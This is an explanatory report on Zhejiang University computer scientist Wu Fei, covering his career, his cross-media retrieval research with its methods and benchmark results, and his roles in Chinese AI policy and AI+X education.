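# Wu Fei and Zhejiang University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence

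## Who is Wu Fei, and how did he come to direct the institute?

Wu Fei (吴飞, born October 1973) is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University (浙江大学) in Hangzhou, eastern China. He became known for his work on cross-media retrieval, which uses one kind of data to search for another, such as a sentence to find matching pictures. He went on to direct the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence (人工智能研究所), and from 2018 to 2020 he led the working group of a Ministry of Education expert group on AI. He has also written AI textbooks for universities and schools. He is now dean of the Undergraduate School, which runs undergraduate teaching across all the university's colleges.

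Wu Fei is a common name, and the university has a second Professor Wu Fei, who works on journalism and public diplomacy. 浙江大学's *吴飞* (2024) gives the second professor's address in the College of Media and International Culture. Both men hold the honorary rank of Qiushi Distinguished Professor, so the rank and university together do not identify either of them. Publication lists are even more confusing. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this report's subject as *Fei Wu 0001*, and at least seven other researchers share the name, including some at Stuttgart, Google Research and several Chinese universities. The safest way to identify him is by his department and co-authors.

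### Degrees and posts

Wu earned his bachelor's degree at Lanzhou University in 1996, his master's at the University of Macau in 1999 and his doctorate at Zhejiang University in 2002. These dates come from short biographies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) added to its translation of the ministry's list of its AI experts. Wu stayed in Hangzhou after his doctorate. When Zhejiang University nominated him for a teaching prize in 2021, it credited him with twenty years of undergraduate teaching, so he must have started at about the time he finished his doctorate.

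He spent one long period abroad, as a visiting scholar in the statistics department of the University of California, Berkeley, from October 2009 to August 2010. Zhejiang University's New Star Program paid for the stay, according to Chongqing University's *Fei Wu*, an undated biography of him as a member of an academic committee there. The biography is in poor English and seems to describe Wu as a former head of the Berkeley department, but it probably means that a former head hosted him. It lists statistical learning among his research interests, along with AI, cross-media computing and multimedia retrieval. None of his biographies describes what he worked on at Berkeley, so it is unclear whether his interest in statistical learning began there.

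In 2011 the Ministry of Education chose Wu for its New Century Excellent Talents programme, and in 2016 he won the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars, a competitive grant for researchers under 45. The second award matters more because Chinese universities treat it as a rank as much as a grant. Zhejiang University's page about Wu's team describes the staff as a ladder, with holders of this award at the top, followed by holders of the equivalent award for younger scholars and then other core members. Wu also ran a project under the 973 Program, the state's basic research scheme, and served as deputy director of a visual perception laboratory that carries the names of the Ministry of Education and Microsoft.

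By November 2019 Wu was both deputy dean of the College of Computer Science and director of the institute. In 2022 the university gave him the Yongping Distinguished Teaching Award, its highest honour for teaching, with a prize of one million yuan. By June 2025 he was dean of the Undergraduate School. The university has published no reason for that appointment, so it is unclear whether the award contributed to it.

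### Pan Yunhe, Zhuang Yueting and the team

AI research at the university began long before Wu's career. According to Media OutReach Newswire's *Fueling Hangzhou's Global AI Rise* (2025), a press release promoting the university, the computer science department opened in 1978 under He Zhijun, who included AI theory and new computer design in its plan. The university also admitted China's first master's students in AI, according to the release, though institutions' claims about their own firsts deserve caution.

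Pan Yunhe, the most important figure in Wu's background, took his master's degree in computer science at the university in 1981, three years after the department opened. He had trained as an architect at Tongji University in Shanghai, and his early work remained close to design. The Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan* calls him a pioneer of computer art and intelligent computer-aided design in China, and credits him with the ideas of cross-media intelligence and AI 2.0. He was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006, throughout Wu's doctorate and first years on the staff. From 2006 to 2014 he was executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national body that elects leading engineers and advises the government. He also became head of the expert committee that advises on China's AI strategy.

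Zhuang Yueting was closer to Wu's daily work. Zhejiang University's *ZHUANGYUETING* (2024) describes him as a professor and former dean of the College of Computer Science, and lists his fields as AI, multimedia information analysis and digital libraries. These fields overlap closely with Wu's interests.

Wu now leads the cross-media model collaborative computing team, the successor to a research group that Pan and Zhuang built up around 2000. "Cross-media" methods relate text, images, audio and video to one another and reason over them together. "Model collaboration", the newer part of the name, means having different AI models share a task. The team has grown well beyond one department. Of the seventeen colleagues whom the university profiles alongside Wu, eight have posts in its new School of Artificial Intelligence, and others work in the law school, the media college and the software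 school.

Wu finished his master's in 1999 and his doctorate in 2002, so he was very probably a doctoral student in Hangzhou when the group took shape. He presumably rose within it, though his biographies do not say so or name his doctoral supervisor, and the team's own history does not date the change of leader. His later work with Pan is better documented. When the ministry set up its expert group in 2018, it made Pan chief of the Advisory Group and Wu chief of the Working Group, whose duties included the Advisory Group's routine business. In 2025 the two headed the list of winners of a provincial teaching prize.

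### What Pan meant by AI 2.0

Much of what Wu did after 2016 uses a vocabulary that Pan supplied. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, defined AI 2.0 as a new generation of AI that rests on a new information environment and serves new goals. By the environment he meant the internet, mobile devices, sensor networks and the data they produce; the goals were those of society at large, such as better-run cities, factories and hospitals. He set out five directions for research:

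- **Big-data intelligence** turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge. Pan's example was AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten Lee Sedol by four games to one that March, though he added that deep learning models were hard to explain and to generalise.
- **Crowd intelligence** organises many people over the internet to solve a problem together. In the online game EyeWire, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to map nerve cells in the retina.
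- **Cross-media intelligence** combines sight, sound and language, as people do when they recognise, infer or design something.
- **Human-machine hybrid intelligence** joins the abilities of people and computers, for instance in exoskeletons or in surgery that a surgeon and a machine perform together.
- **Autonomous intelligent systems** are machines that act by themselves. Pan expected more from driverless vehicles and unmanned aircraft than from robots modelled on animals.

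His case for calling this a new stage rests on his interpretation of AI's history. He counted three setbacks in the field's first sixty years: Britain's Lighthill report of 1973, which dismissed research on robots; Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had spent 850 million dollars by 1992 without solving its main technical problems; and Cyc, an attempt begun in 1984 to write down all of human common sense by hand. In each case, he argued, AI had fallen out of step with changes in the information around it. That explanation fits Cyc, since search engines and web data overtook knowledge that people had typed in, but it fits the Lighthill report less well. Pan's own remark that AI was still in its infancy when Lighthill wrote suggests a different explanation.

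One of the five directions Pan recommended for the country was cross-media computing, the speciality of the group he and Zhuang had built and the field in which Wu had made his career. Pan attributed the concept to Chinese scientists, though researchers elsewhere usually call similar work "multimodal".

### When Wu ran the institute, and what became of it

The institute is less well documented than the people. Wu's biographies list "director of the Institute of Artificial Intelligence" as a title but give no founding date, founder, earlier director or staff count. The press release on the university's AI history, which runs from the department of 1978 to the degree courses of 2018, doesn't mention the institute. Its place in the university can only be inferred from Wu's other posts. He directed it while he was a professor and deputy dean in the College of Computer Science, which suggests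 a research unit attached to that college, although the institute's title includes the name of the whole university.

The earliest firm date for Wu's directorship is November 2019. He is listed as director and deputy dean in a biography printed with Wu (2019), *从关联分析到因果推理*, the abstract of a talk he gave at a Hong Kong symposium on moving from correlation to causal reasoning. He may have held the post by 2018. CSET's entry for him includes the title and is based on a ministry notice from July 2018, but CSET added details from other public sources, so he may not have been director at that time. The Chongqing biography includes the directorship and the 2016 award but omits the ministry appointment of August 2018, which Wu's later biographies tend to mention. It may therefore have been written between the award and the appointment, though the omission is weak evidence.

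How Wu became director is unknown. His biographers cite no university notice of the appointment, and none of them describes a competition, an election or a nomination by Pan or Zhuang. The documented steps are his doctorate, his years on the staff, the 2016 award and the deputy deanship, but it is unclear when the deputy deanship began, and he may have become deputy dean and director at the same time. It is reasonable to guess that he was the obvious candidate, as a prizewinning member of the founders' circle, but no more than a guess.

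The university publicly announces appointments to its more senior posts. *尹建伟任浙江大学计算机学院院长* (2026), a notice on the Chinese science news site ScienceNet (科学网), describes a July 2026 meeting at which an official of the university's Communist Party committee read out the appointment of a new dean of computer science, and a deputy Party secretary explained that the committee had made the choice. It is not clear from the notice whether the committee also chooses institute directors.

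Wu has almost certainly left the post. *Prof. WU Fei* (2022), a Zhejiang University profile for his teaching award, still listed him as "currently Director" in September 2022. In June 2025, the reporter 纪 (2025) wrote in *Zhejiang Daily* about a chemistry student who had contacted Wu in December 2019 to ask how to use AI in making drugs. She introduced Wu as dean of the Undergraduate School and *then* (时任) director of the institute. Chinese journalists normally use that word for a post that someone has since given up. If she chose it with care, Wu stepped down between September 2022 and June 2025.

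Later descriptions of him fit that reading. The university's page on his team, which contains figures up to the end of February 2026, introduces him as dean of the Undergraduate School and does not mention the institute. 叶 (2026), in *当具身智能遇见网络文明 “网络文明大讲堂”活动走进浙江大学*, covered a campus event on 10 October 2026 at which Wu spoke on the ethics of AI, and listed the same deanship and a professorship in the School of Artificial Intelligence. Biographies often leave out minor titles once someone holds a more senior one, so the absence of the directorship from both would be weak evidence without the word in the newspaper. No source found so far names a successor.

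Wu's professorship has also changed. In June 2025, 纪 still listed him in the College of Computer Science. He has since joined the School of Artificial Intelligence (人工智能学院), which is separate from the institute despite the similar name. The School teaches as well as doing research, and Yang Yang, a member of Wu's team, heads its AI department. The School's founding date is uncertain, but it probably existed by summer 2025, because one of the speakers at the October event was a graduate of its class of 2025, though the reporter may have used the School's name for a degree that predates it. The School did not replace the College of Computer Science, which received its new dean in July 2026.

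It is unclear what happened to the institute when the School opened. The School may have absorbed it, since so many of Wu's colleagues now work there, or it may survive within the college under another director. The university's accounts of the School, the college and the team don't indicate which is more likely.

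## What did Wu contribute to cross-media retrieval?

From the mid-2000s on, Wu wrote papers on cross-media retrieval with Zhuang Yueting and others in Hangzhou. The most distinctive, from 2013, describes a single model trained to search from text to images and from images to text.

### Why a picture and a paragraph have no distance

In the early 2010s, a retrieval program typically stored a text as a list of word counts. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, every text became a vector of 5,000 numbers, most of them zero. For each image, software found distinctive points, sorted them into perhaps 1,000 clusters of similar-looking patches, and counted the points in each cluster. Researchers called the clusters "visual words".

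Ordinary distance formulas can't compare a vector of 5,000 numbers with one of 1,000. Cutting both to the same length wouldn't help, because the fortieth number might be the count of the word "river" in one and of patches of striped texture in the other. In *An Overview of Cross-media Retrieval*, Peng, Huang and Zhao (2017) call this mismatch the "media gap".

The classic remedy is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936. It learns from matched pairs, such as encyclopedia pictures and the paragraphs beside them. Write $x$ for an image's vector and $y$ for its text's vector. CCA looks for weights $a$ and $b$ that turn each vector into a single number, $a^\top x$ and $b^\top y$, so that the two numbers rise and fall together across the pairs as closely as possible:

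$$\rho = \max_{a,b}\ \frac{a^\top C_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top C_{xx}\, a}\ \sqrt{b^\top C_{yy}\, b}}$$

Here $C_{xy}$ is the covariance between image features and text features, while $C_{xx}$ and $C_{yy}$ are the covariances within each medium. Because of the denominator, making the weights larger does not increase the correlation. CCA then finds more pairs of weights, each with outputs uncorrelated with those of the earlier pairs, until it has a chosen number $k$. This gives every image and text $k$ coordinates in a common space, and a search returns the nearest neighbours of the query.

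In *Learning Semantic Correlations for Cross-Media Retrieval*, Wu, Zhang and Zhuang (2006) built a space of this kind and used polar coordinates to judge distances in it. Because a system can learn only some of the connections between media from a small training set, they also let users correct the results, which is known as relevance feedback. They reported a significant improvement over systems that searched images or audio by content alone. Hardoon, Szedmak and Shawe-Taylor (2004) had already used a kernel version of CCA, which can capture curved relationships, to find web images from text in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*.

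Two years later, Zhuang, Yang and Wu (2008) used a graph instead of a projected space in *Mining Semantic Correlation of Heterogeneous Multimedia Data for Cross-Media Retrieval*. Every image, text and sound clip was a node. The links reflected how similar two items of the same medium were and which items occurred in the same document. The program gave the query a positive score, spread that score along the links, and returned the items of the wanted medium with the highest scores. Results that a user approved became extra queries in that user's search, and the judgments of all users refined the graph over time. Peng and colleagues point out that graphs like this take a lot of time and memory to build and work poorly for queries from outside the collection.

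### Scoring a ranked list

The later papers report their results as mean average precision, which is easiest to follow on a small case. Suppose a user submits a paragraph about city parks, which belongs to the category "geography", and the program returns five images:

| Rank | Category of the image | Relevant? | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | geography | yes | 1/1 = 1.000 |
| 2 | history | no | |
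| 3 | geography | yes | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 4 | warfare | no | |
| 5 | geography | yes | 3/5 = 0.600 |

Precision at a rank is the share of relevant images among those returned up to that rank. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks that hold a relevant image, so here it is (1.000 + 0.667 + 0.600) / 3 = 0.756. It would have been 1 if the two wrong images had come last, and 0.478 if they had come first. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these scores over all queries. If a second query scored 0.5, the MAP of the two would be 0.628.

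In most of these tests, "relevant" only means "in the same category", so any sports photograph is a correct answer to any sports article. In the 2013 papers, the measure also covers only the top 50 results and divides by the number of relevant items among those 50, not in the whole collection. A program that puts one relevant image first and 49 irrelevant ones after it therefore gets a perfect score. With ten categories of equal size, a random ordering would score about 0.16, so 0.16 is a better baseline than 0.

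### Translating between two dictionaries

In *Supervised Coupled Dictionary Learning with Group Structures for Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2013) objected to CCA's assumption that the two media share a common space, because a photograph often shows a good deal that its text never mentions. Their method, SliM2, gives each medium its own "dictionary", a set of typical patterns called atoms, and describes each item as a weighted mix of a few atoms. It then learns to translate one medium's weights into the other's. Wu was the third of five authors.

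With $X^{(m)}$ for the features of medium $m$, $D^{(m)}$ for its dictionary, $A^{(m)}$ for the weights and $W^{(m)}$ for the translation, training minimises

$$\sum_m \|X^{(m)}-D^{(m)}A^{(m)}\|_F^2+\sum_m\sum_l \lambda_m\|A^{(m)}_{:,\Omega_l}\|_{1,2}+\beta\sum_m\sum_{n\neq m}\|A^{(n)}-W^{(m)}A^{(m)}\|_F^2+\gamma\sum_m\|W^{(m)}\|_F^2$$

The first term penalises mixes that rebuild the original features badly. The second uses the category labels and is smallest when all the items in category $l$, such as sports photographs, use the same few atoms. The $\beta$ term penalises bad translations between media, and the last keeps the translations simple. No known shortcut solves for all three unknowns (weights, dictionaries and translations) at once, so the algorithm fixes two, solves for the other, and repeats this for each in turn until the values settle. To answer a text query, the program finds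 the text's weights, translates them, builds an imaginary image from the image dictionary and looks for the real images closest to it.

The main test used 2,866 image-text pairs from Wikipedia's featured articles, in ten categories, with 2,173 pairs for training and 693 for testing. SliM2 had the best MAP for image queries, at 0.240 against 0.177 for CCA and 0.225 for GMA, an extension of CCA that also uses category labels. For text queries, GMA beat SliM2 by 0.215 to 0.203. SliM2 also did better on image queries and GMA on text queries when the feature vectors were longer, and on NUS-WIDE, a collection of tagged Flickr photographs.

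Zhuang and colleagues preferred a second measure, the share of queries for which the one item paired with the query appears in the top fifth of the list. Random ranking would score 0.20. On Wikipedia, SliM2 scored highest for both image queries (0.390) and text queries (0.284), though plain CCA beat it on text queries in NUS-WIDE. The preference is reasonable, since finding the paired item by luck is harder than finding something in the right category.

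The comparison with SCDL is the most informative because SCDL also learns dictionaries and a translation between them, but doesn't use the labels. Other researchers had designed it for sharpening images and turning photographs into sketches. It scored 0.234 on Wikipedia image queries, only 0.006 below SliM2. Most of the gain over CCA there came from the dictionaries and translation, which SliM2 borrowed, and its new use of labels added little. The labels helped more on NUS-WIDE, where they raised the text-query score from 0.260 to 0.292.

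### Training both directions at once

*Cross-Media Semantic Representation via Bi-directional Learning to Rank* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2013) deserves the most attention. Wu and his co-authors argued that earlier methods such as CCA optimised the wrong objective, because they pulled matching pairs together, while users care about the order of the results. Other methods did learn from rankings, but each trained in only one direction, either using text to search for images or images to search for text.

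Their model, Bi-CMSRM, has two matrices. $U$ maps a text $t$ into a common space of at most 200 dimensions and $V$ maps an image $p$ into the same space, where a dot product measures how well they match:

$$f(t,p)=(Ut)^\top (Vp)$$

The training data consist of queries with ranked answers. For each text in the training set, the researchers drew 40 images at random and marked them relevant or irrelevant, and they did the same for each image with 40 texts. Training then solves

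$$\min_{U,V,\xi\ge 0}\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\right)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_{1,i}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+M}\xi_{2,j}$$

where the $N$ text queries and $M$ image queries each bring their own constraints. For every query, the correct ranking must beat each wrong ranking by a margin of at least one minus the wrong ranking's average precision. Bad rankings must therefore lose by more than nearly correct ones. Where the model misses a margin, the slack variable $\xi$ records the shortfall and the objective charges for it. In this way the quantity used for scoring enters the training directly.

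Forty images have about $8\times10^{47}$ possible orders, too many to check. For each query, the algorithm finds the ranking that most violates the constraint and adds it to a working list. It then solves the smaller problem limited to that list and repeats. It usually stopped within 200 rounds.

Training on image queries can also help with text queries. A text with its relevant images teaches the model that those images belong together, but gives it much less information about where to place other texts on the same subject, so it may put a new text in the wrong place. An image with its relevant texts provides that missing information.

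The researchers tested this on Wikipedia, with 1,500 queries for training, 500 for tuning and 866 for testing, and on a larger selection from NUS-WIDE. Their rivals were CCA and two one-directional ranking methods, PAMIR and SSI. Uni-CMSRM is their own model with one direction of training removed. The MAP scores for the top 50 results were:

| Method | Wikipedia, text query | Wikipedia, image query | NUS-WIDE, text query | NUS-WIDE, image query |
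|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| PAMIR | 0.309 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.500 |
| SSI | 0.282 | 0.234 | 0.216 | 0.410 |
| Uni-CMSRM | 0.366 | 0.257 | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| Bi-CMSRM | 0.398 | 0.260 | 0.322 | 0.495 |

Bi-CMSRM performed best in three of the four comparisons, and its text-query result on Wikipedia was a large improvement by the standards of the time. Adding the second direction explains only part of that improvement, the 0.032 gained between Uni-CMSRM and Bi-CMSRM. The larger gain, 0.084 between SSI and Uni-CMSRM, came from the ranking loss and the margins, which *A Low Rank Structural Large Margin Method for Cross-Modal Ranking* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2013) had already introduced for one direction earlier that year. Bi-CMSRM still has a practical advantage, since a single model handles both directions.

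Wu and colleagues attributed the narrow loss on NUS-WIDE image queries to short texts. A NUS-WIDE photograph has fewer than eight tags on average, against 117 words for a Wikipedia image, which leaves little text for building a common space of meanings. That may be right, but it doesn't fit easily with the results for NUS-WIDE text queries. Those queries consist of the same short tags, yet the second direction gave its biggest gain on them.

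The comparison also leaves out SliM2 and GMA, which had beaten SliM2 on text queries. Scores from the two papers can't be compared directly, because the data split and the word weighting changed between them. CCA's text-query score on Wikipedia, with vectors of the same length, was 0.186 in the dictionary paper and 0.234 in this one.

### Making search faster

Retrieval has to be fast as well as accurate. Comparing a query with millions of long vectors is slow, so researchers turned to hashing, which replaces each vector with a short code that a computer can compare quickly. In *Sparse Multi-Modal Hashing* (2014), Wu, Yu and colleagues combined hashing with the dictionary idea. They recorded similarities within and between media in a hypergraph, a graph whose links can join more than two items, and learned the dictionaries from it. An item's code is the set of dictionary atoms it uses.

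The method compares two items by measuring how much their sets of atoms overlap, using a variant of the Jaccard index. The plain index is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets. If one item uses atoms 3, 8 and 20 and another uses 3, 20 and 41, they share two of four distinct atoms, so the plain index is 0.5. The paper reports better results than other methods on two datasets, by both MAP and the true-partner measure.

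In the same year the group began to use neural networks. *Cross-Media Hashing with Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2014) used them for hashing, and *Learning Multimodal Neural Network with Ranking Examples* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2014) used them for ranking. Peng and colleagues later complained, fairly, that the first paper and several similar ones from elsewhere reported accuracy on sets as small as the 2,866 Wikipedia pairs, which are too few to show that hashing saves time.

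### Wu's share, and how the methods ranked later

The overview by Peng and colleagues is a useful outside check, because they worked at Peking University and had their own methods to promote. Wu is an author of 13 of its 107 references and first author of four. Zhuang co-authored all 13. This fits a joint programme better than a solo one, and it isn't clear from the papers who had which idea. Some co-authors worked outside Hangzhou, such as Shuicheng Yan of the National University of Singapore and Yong Rui of Microsoft Research Asia, who both co-authored the Bi-CMSRM paper.

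The overview devotes the most space to Wu's work under learning to rank. Three of the four methods it lists there are his, and it uses Bi-CMSRM as the example of ranking in both directions. This is the best evidence that he helped open a line of research, whereas in dictionary learning and CCA he and his colleagues mainly adapted other people's tools, though they did so skillfully.

It is harder to tell how well Wu's methods held up. Peng and colleagues made a comparison the field needed by testing thirteen methods on the same data, but they included none of Wu's, so their benchmark doesn't rank SliM2, Bi-CMSRM or the hashing method. Five of the thirteen came from Peng's own group, and those five took the top five places on average in searches from one medium to another. The study also casts doubt on the Wikipedia dataset that all sides had relied on, because its categories overlap. For example,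 an article on a battle could belong under warfare or history.

### What replaced these methods

In one experiment in the overview, Peng and colleagues used the same retrieval methods but replaced the counts of visual words with features from AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. On the Wikipedia dataset, the average MAP of their best method rose from 0.360 to 0.459, and that of their second best from 0.335 to 0.452. The two methods had originally been 0.025 apart, so changing the features made about four times as much difference as choosing the better method. But plain CCA got worse, falling from 0.254 to 0.193.

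Even then, most neural methods for cross-media search took ready-made features as their input. The decisive change was to train the whole chain, from pixels and words to the common space, in one go. OpenAI's CLIP, which came out in 2021, did this with 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. It has one network for images and one for texts. In each training step it takes a batch of pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. For each image it then minimises

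$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

which is small only when the image's own text scores far above all the others. The parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. CLIP applies the same loss to each text over all the images.

CLIP has the same outline as Bi-CMSRM, the method in the 2013 paper: a separate mapping for each medium, a dot product in a common space, and training in both directions. This doesn't make CLIP a descendant of Bi-CMSRM, since several groups were working with shared spaces by then. By the time of CLIP, networks were deeper and more data was available. *Survey on deep learning based cross-modal retrieval* sorts methods by the information they learn from: items that occur together, known pairs, or semantic labels. Wu's 2013 papers depended on category labels, while CLIP needed only images and texts that occurred together, which are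 abundant on the web.

The tests also became harder. On Flickr30K, a standard set of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked the correct photograph first among 1,000 for about 69% of captions, without training on that set.

Retrieval in 2025 and 2026 still uses the common space, with larger networks. Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2, from February 2025, keeps two separate encoders but independently classifies each image-text pair in a batch as a match or a mismatch. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, from January 2026, is built on a vision-language model and places text, images, screenshots and video in one space. A companion model then processes the query together with each of the top candidates and reorders the results. This second pass is slower but can catch distinctions that a single vector tends to blur, such as whether a dog is chasing a child or being chased.

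## What has Wu done in national AI policy and education?

Wu's work on national AI policy began well before CLIP appeared.

### From AI 2.0 to a ministry expert group

The national AI policy began with Pan Yunhe's idea of AI 2.0, which grew out of a study at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The eight areas of basic theory in the State Council's national AI plan, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), are Pan's five research directions plus advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The plan's English translation has "swarm" intelligence where Pan had "crowd" intelligence. The overlap is good evidence that Pan influenced the plan, but not that Wu did.

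The State Council set goals in three steps:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | level with the world's most advanced | over 150 billion yuan | first ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | world-leading in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | first AI laws, and the ability to assess AI's security |
| 2030 | world-leading overall | over 1 trillion yuan | more complete laws and ethical norms |

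It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in theory, algorithms and chips, and had far too few AI specialists. To train more, it called for universities to open AI majors and try "AI + X", which combines AI with subjects such as biology, law or sociology.

In April 2018, the *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, issued by China's Ministry of Education, turned these aims into tasks for universities. The ministry wanted new majors, textbooks and open online courses, and it encouraged professors to help bring AI into elementary and middle schools. One of the plan's four basic principles was military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between the armed forces and civilian institutions.

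That summer the ministry set up its AI Technology Innovation Expert Group to advise on the action plan. According to the founding notice, which CSET translated, the group consisted of an Advisory Group under Pan and a Working Group under Wu. The Advisory Group advised universities on training, research and cooperation with companies. Its members included several university presidents, among them Zhejiang University's, and managers from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and Microsoft Research Asia. The Working Group was made up of university researchers, who handled the Advisory Group's routine work and carried out special tasks and studies for the ministry. Wu's deputies were Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Li Bo of Beihang University. The term ran from 1 August 2018 to 31 December 2020.

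Wu took up the post after the government had finished both plans, so any part he had in writing them must have come through another role. The spread of AI majors can't simply be credited to the group either, because the State Council had called for them a year before the group existed. *人工智能及其交叉人才培养* (Chen, 2023), a set of slides on AI teaching by a colleague of Wu's, reports that the number of universities with AI majors grew from 35 in the first batch of 2018 to 440 by December 2022. Wu's biographies don't connect any particular decision to the group's advice. Zhejiang University's 2022 profile says he "participated in and witnessed" major national plans, but doesn't make clear whether he helped draft them.

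Wu's other national post may have given him more direct influence. Zhejiang University's 2021 nomination form for his teaching prize lists him as a guideline expert for the AI megaproject of "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a state research programme. Guideline experts help write the calls for proposals, so they have a say in what the state pays for. One of the megaproject's grants went to Zhihai (智海), a teaching platform that Wu's institute had launched in July 2020. Xiao Jun, another professor at the institute, was the project leader. The form doesn't name the topics Wu worked on, and it is unclear whether he had any part in the call for that one.

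### The 2020 article

In June 2020 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published "Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China", with Wu as the first-named author and Pan as corresponding author. *A Panorama of AI in China*, an alumni article from the University of Science and Technology of China, names Zhu Mingjie, who heads a company that sells AI for financial risk management, as one of the other first authors. The AI Young Scientists Union, a Shanghai body that Zhu co-founded and Pan helps to chair, organised the paper. Other authors came from leading universities and from companies such as ByteDance and Meituan. The paper is therefore best read as an account of the national plan by people with a stake in it.

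Wu and his co-authors argued that China's progress depended on cooperation between universities, government and industry. Their main example was a set of fifteen national "open innovation platforms" that the science ministry had assigned companies to lead, including Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI*, Synced's news report on their article, lists face and speech recognition and a market of some 840 million internet users among China's strengths.

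The article names three obstacles: too few skilled people, an immature AI "ecosystem" and unsolved ethical problems. It calls for China to train more of its own specialists, standardise AI ethics and support long-term basic research. At least in USTC's summary, the article treats ethics as an obstacle to the wide use of AI, which is a narrower concern than whether some uses should go ahead at all. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) covers ethics in more depth, but the Wu there is Wenjun Wu, a different researcher. Wu Fei is linked to that paper through its other two authors: Huang, who was his deputy in the Working Group, and Gong Ke, who sat on the Advisory Group.

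Synced also reported that many of the article's authors had taken part in different stages of the national plan. This is the closest thing to evidence that Wu helped make the plan, but it is weak, because "many" may not include him and the stages may include carrying out the plan as well as drafting it.

### AI+X and Zhihai

Wu's part is much easier to trace in teaching. The AI+X programme offers the combined training that the State Council had asked for, as a short course of study alongside a student's main degree. Experts from Zhejiang, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing and Tongji universities and the University of Science and Technology of China reviewed the plan in December 2020. The six universities launched it in January 2021 with Huawei, Baidu and SenseTime. The universities share courses, recognise one another's credits and sign a joint certificate. Wu taught the general introduction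 to AI in the first course, which ran from April to July 2021 and had 300 students from outside computer science. That November, Wu Fei, He Qinming and Wu Chao presented the programme to international readers in *AI+X Micro-Program Fosters Interdisciplinary Skills in China* (2021).

The fullest description is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design of Embedded Interdisciplinary Educational Program*. A student has to collect twelve credits:

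| Part | Minimum credits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 0 | optional preparation, such as Python or data structures |
| Foundation | 6 | machine learning, programming frameworks and lectures on new research |
| Modular | 4 | courses from two of six fields, such as robotics or intelligent decision-making |
| Algorithms | 1 | practical work, mostly with companies such as Baidu or Intel |
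| Interdisciplinary | 1 | one of ten courses, such as AI and law or AI and pharmacy |

Students take seven courses over one or two years, nearly all online. AI ethics is one of the ten interdisciplinary options, so a student can earn the certificate without taking it.

More than 2,000 people applied for the 300 places. In April 2022, a year after the start, 66 students received certificates. Students could take two years, so it was too early to calculate a completion rate. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still gave 66 as the number of graduates from the first batch. If that figure was up to date, only 22% finished.

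Zhang and colleagues call the programme successful, but they didn't test what anyone learned. They interviewed five teachers and collected ten documents. According to internal figures they cite, more than 84% of the first graduates went on to further study, over half of them in fields related to AI. Of the graduates who answered a follow-up survey, 94% had joined to prepare for interdisciplinary research. The graduates had chosen an extra AI course at a top university and finished it, so many would probably have gone on to such study anyway. The researchers didn't compare them with the 1,700 applicants who missed out, though that group would have been easy to find. The researchers also belong to the national project that funds Zhihai, the programme's platform.

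One well-documented case shows the difficulty. The chemistry undergraduate who wrote to Wu in 2019 later did well in AI+X and asked to do a doctorate with him. According to *Zhejiang Daily* reporter Ji (纪, 2025), Wu turned him down at first because he had only one doctoral place a year and thought the subject too technical for someone without a computing degree. Wu changed his mind after the student opened his laptop and showed him his research on working out how to synthesise drugs, along with the AI courses he had taken. AI+X may have helped the student, but he had been looking for a way into AI more than a year before the programme began.

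Students get practical experience through Zhihai. They write and run programs in its online workshop, using software frameworks from companies such as Huawei and Baidu. The workshop also provides data, example cases and computing power. In one exercise they use linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, to predict how carbon dioxide emissions affect global warming. A teacher told Zhang and colleagues that universities needed a neutral platform so they could teach the principles of AI rather than merely train students to use one company's products. That aim is sensible, though much of the platform still relies on the companies' tools.

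The 2021 nomination form included a plan to expand far beyond 300 students over the next three years, reaching 800 universities in central and western China, 5,000 teachers and over a million students. Zhejiang University's *Top 5 universities in East China unite to launch revolutionary "AI+X" micro-major* (2025) still describes the expansion into those regions as under way, and gives no numbers. It announced a relaunch by five of the original six universities and does not explain why Tongji is missing.

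### Textbooks and the national course

Wu's university textbook, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence: Models and Algorithms* (人工智能导论：模型与算法), was almost certainly published in May 2020. That date comes from the university's 2021 nomination form, a formal record that also names the publisher, Higher Education Press. The university's 2022 profile gives the date as autumn 2019, but it is a short promotional piece written later, and its writer may have confused the book with Wu's high-school textbook, *First Steps in Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能初步), which was published in December 2019.

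According to Chen, schools use the high-school book across Zhejiang and in ten other provinces and cities, including Beijing and Yunnan. It belongs to an elective part of the information technology curriculum, so wide adoption doesn't mean most pupils read it.

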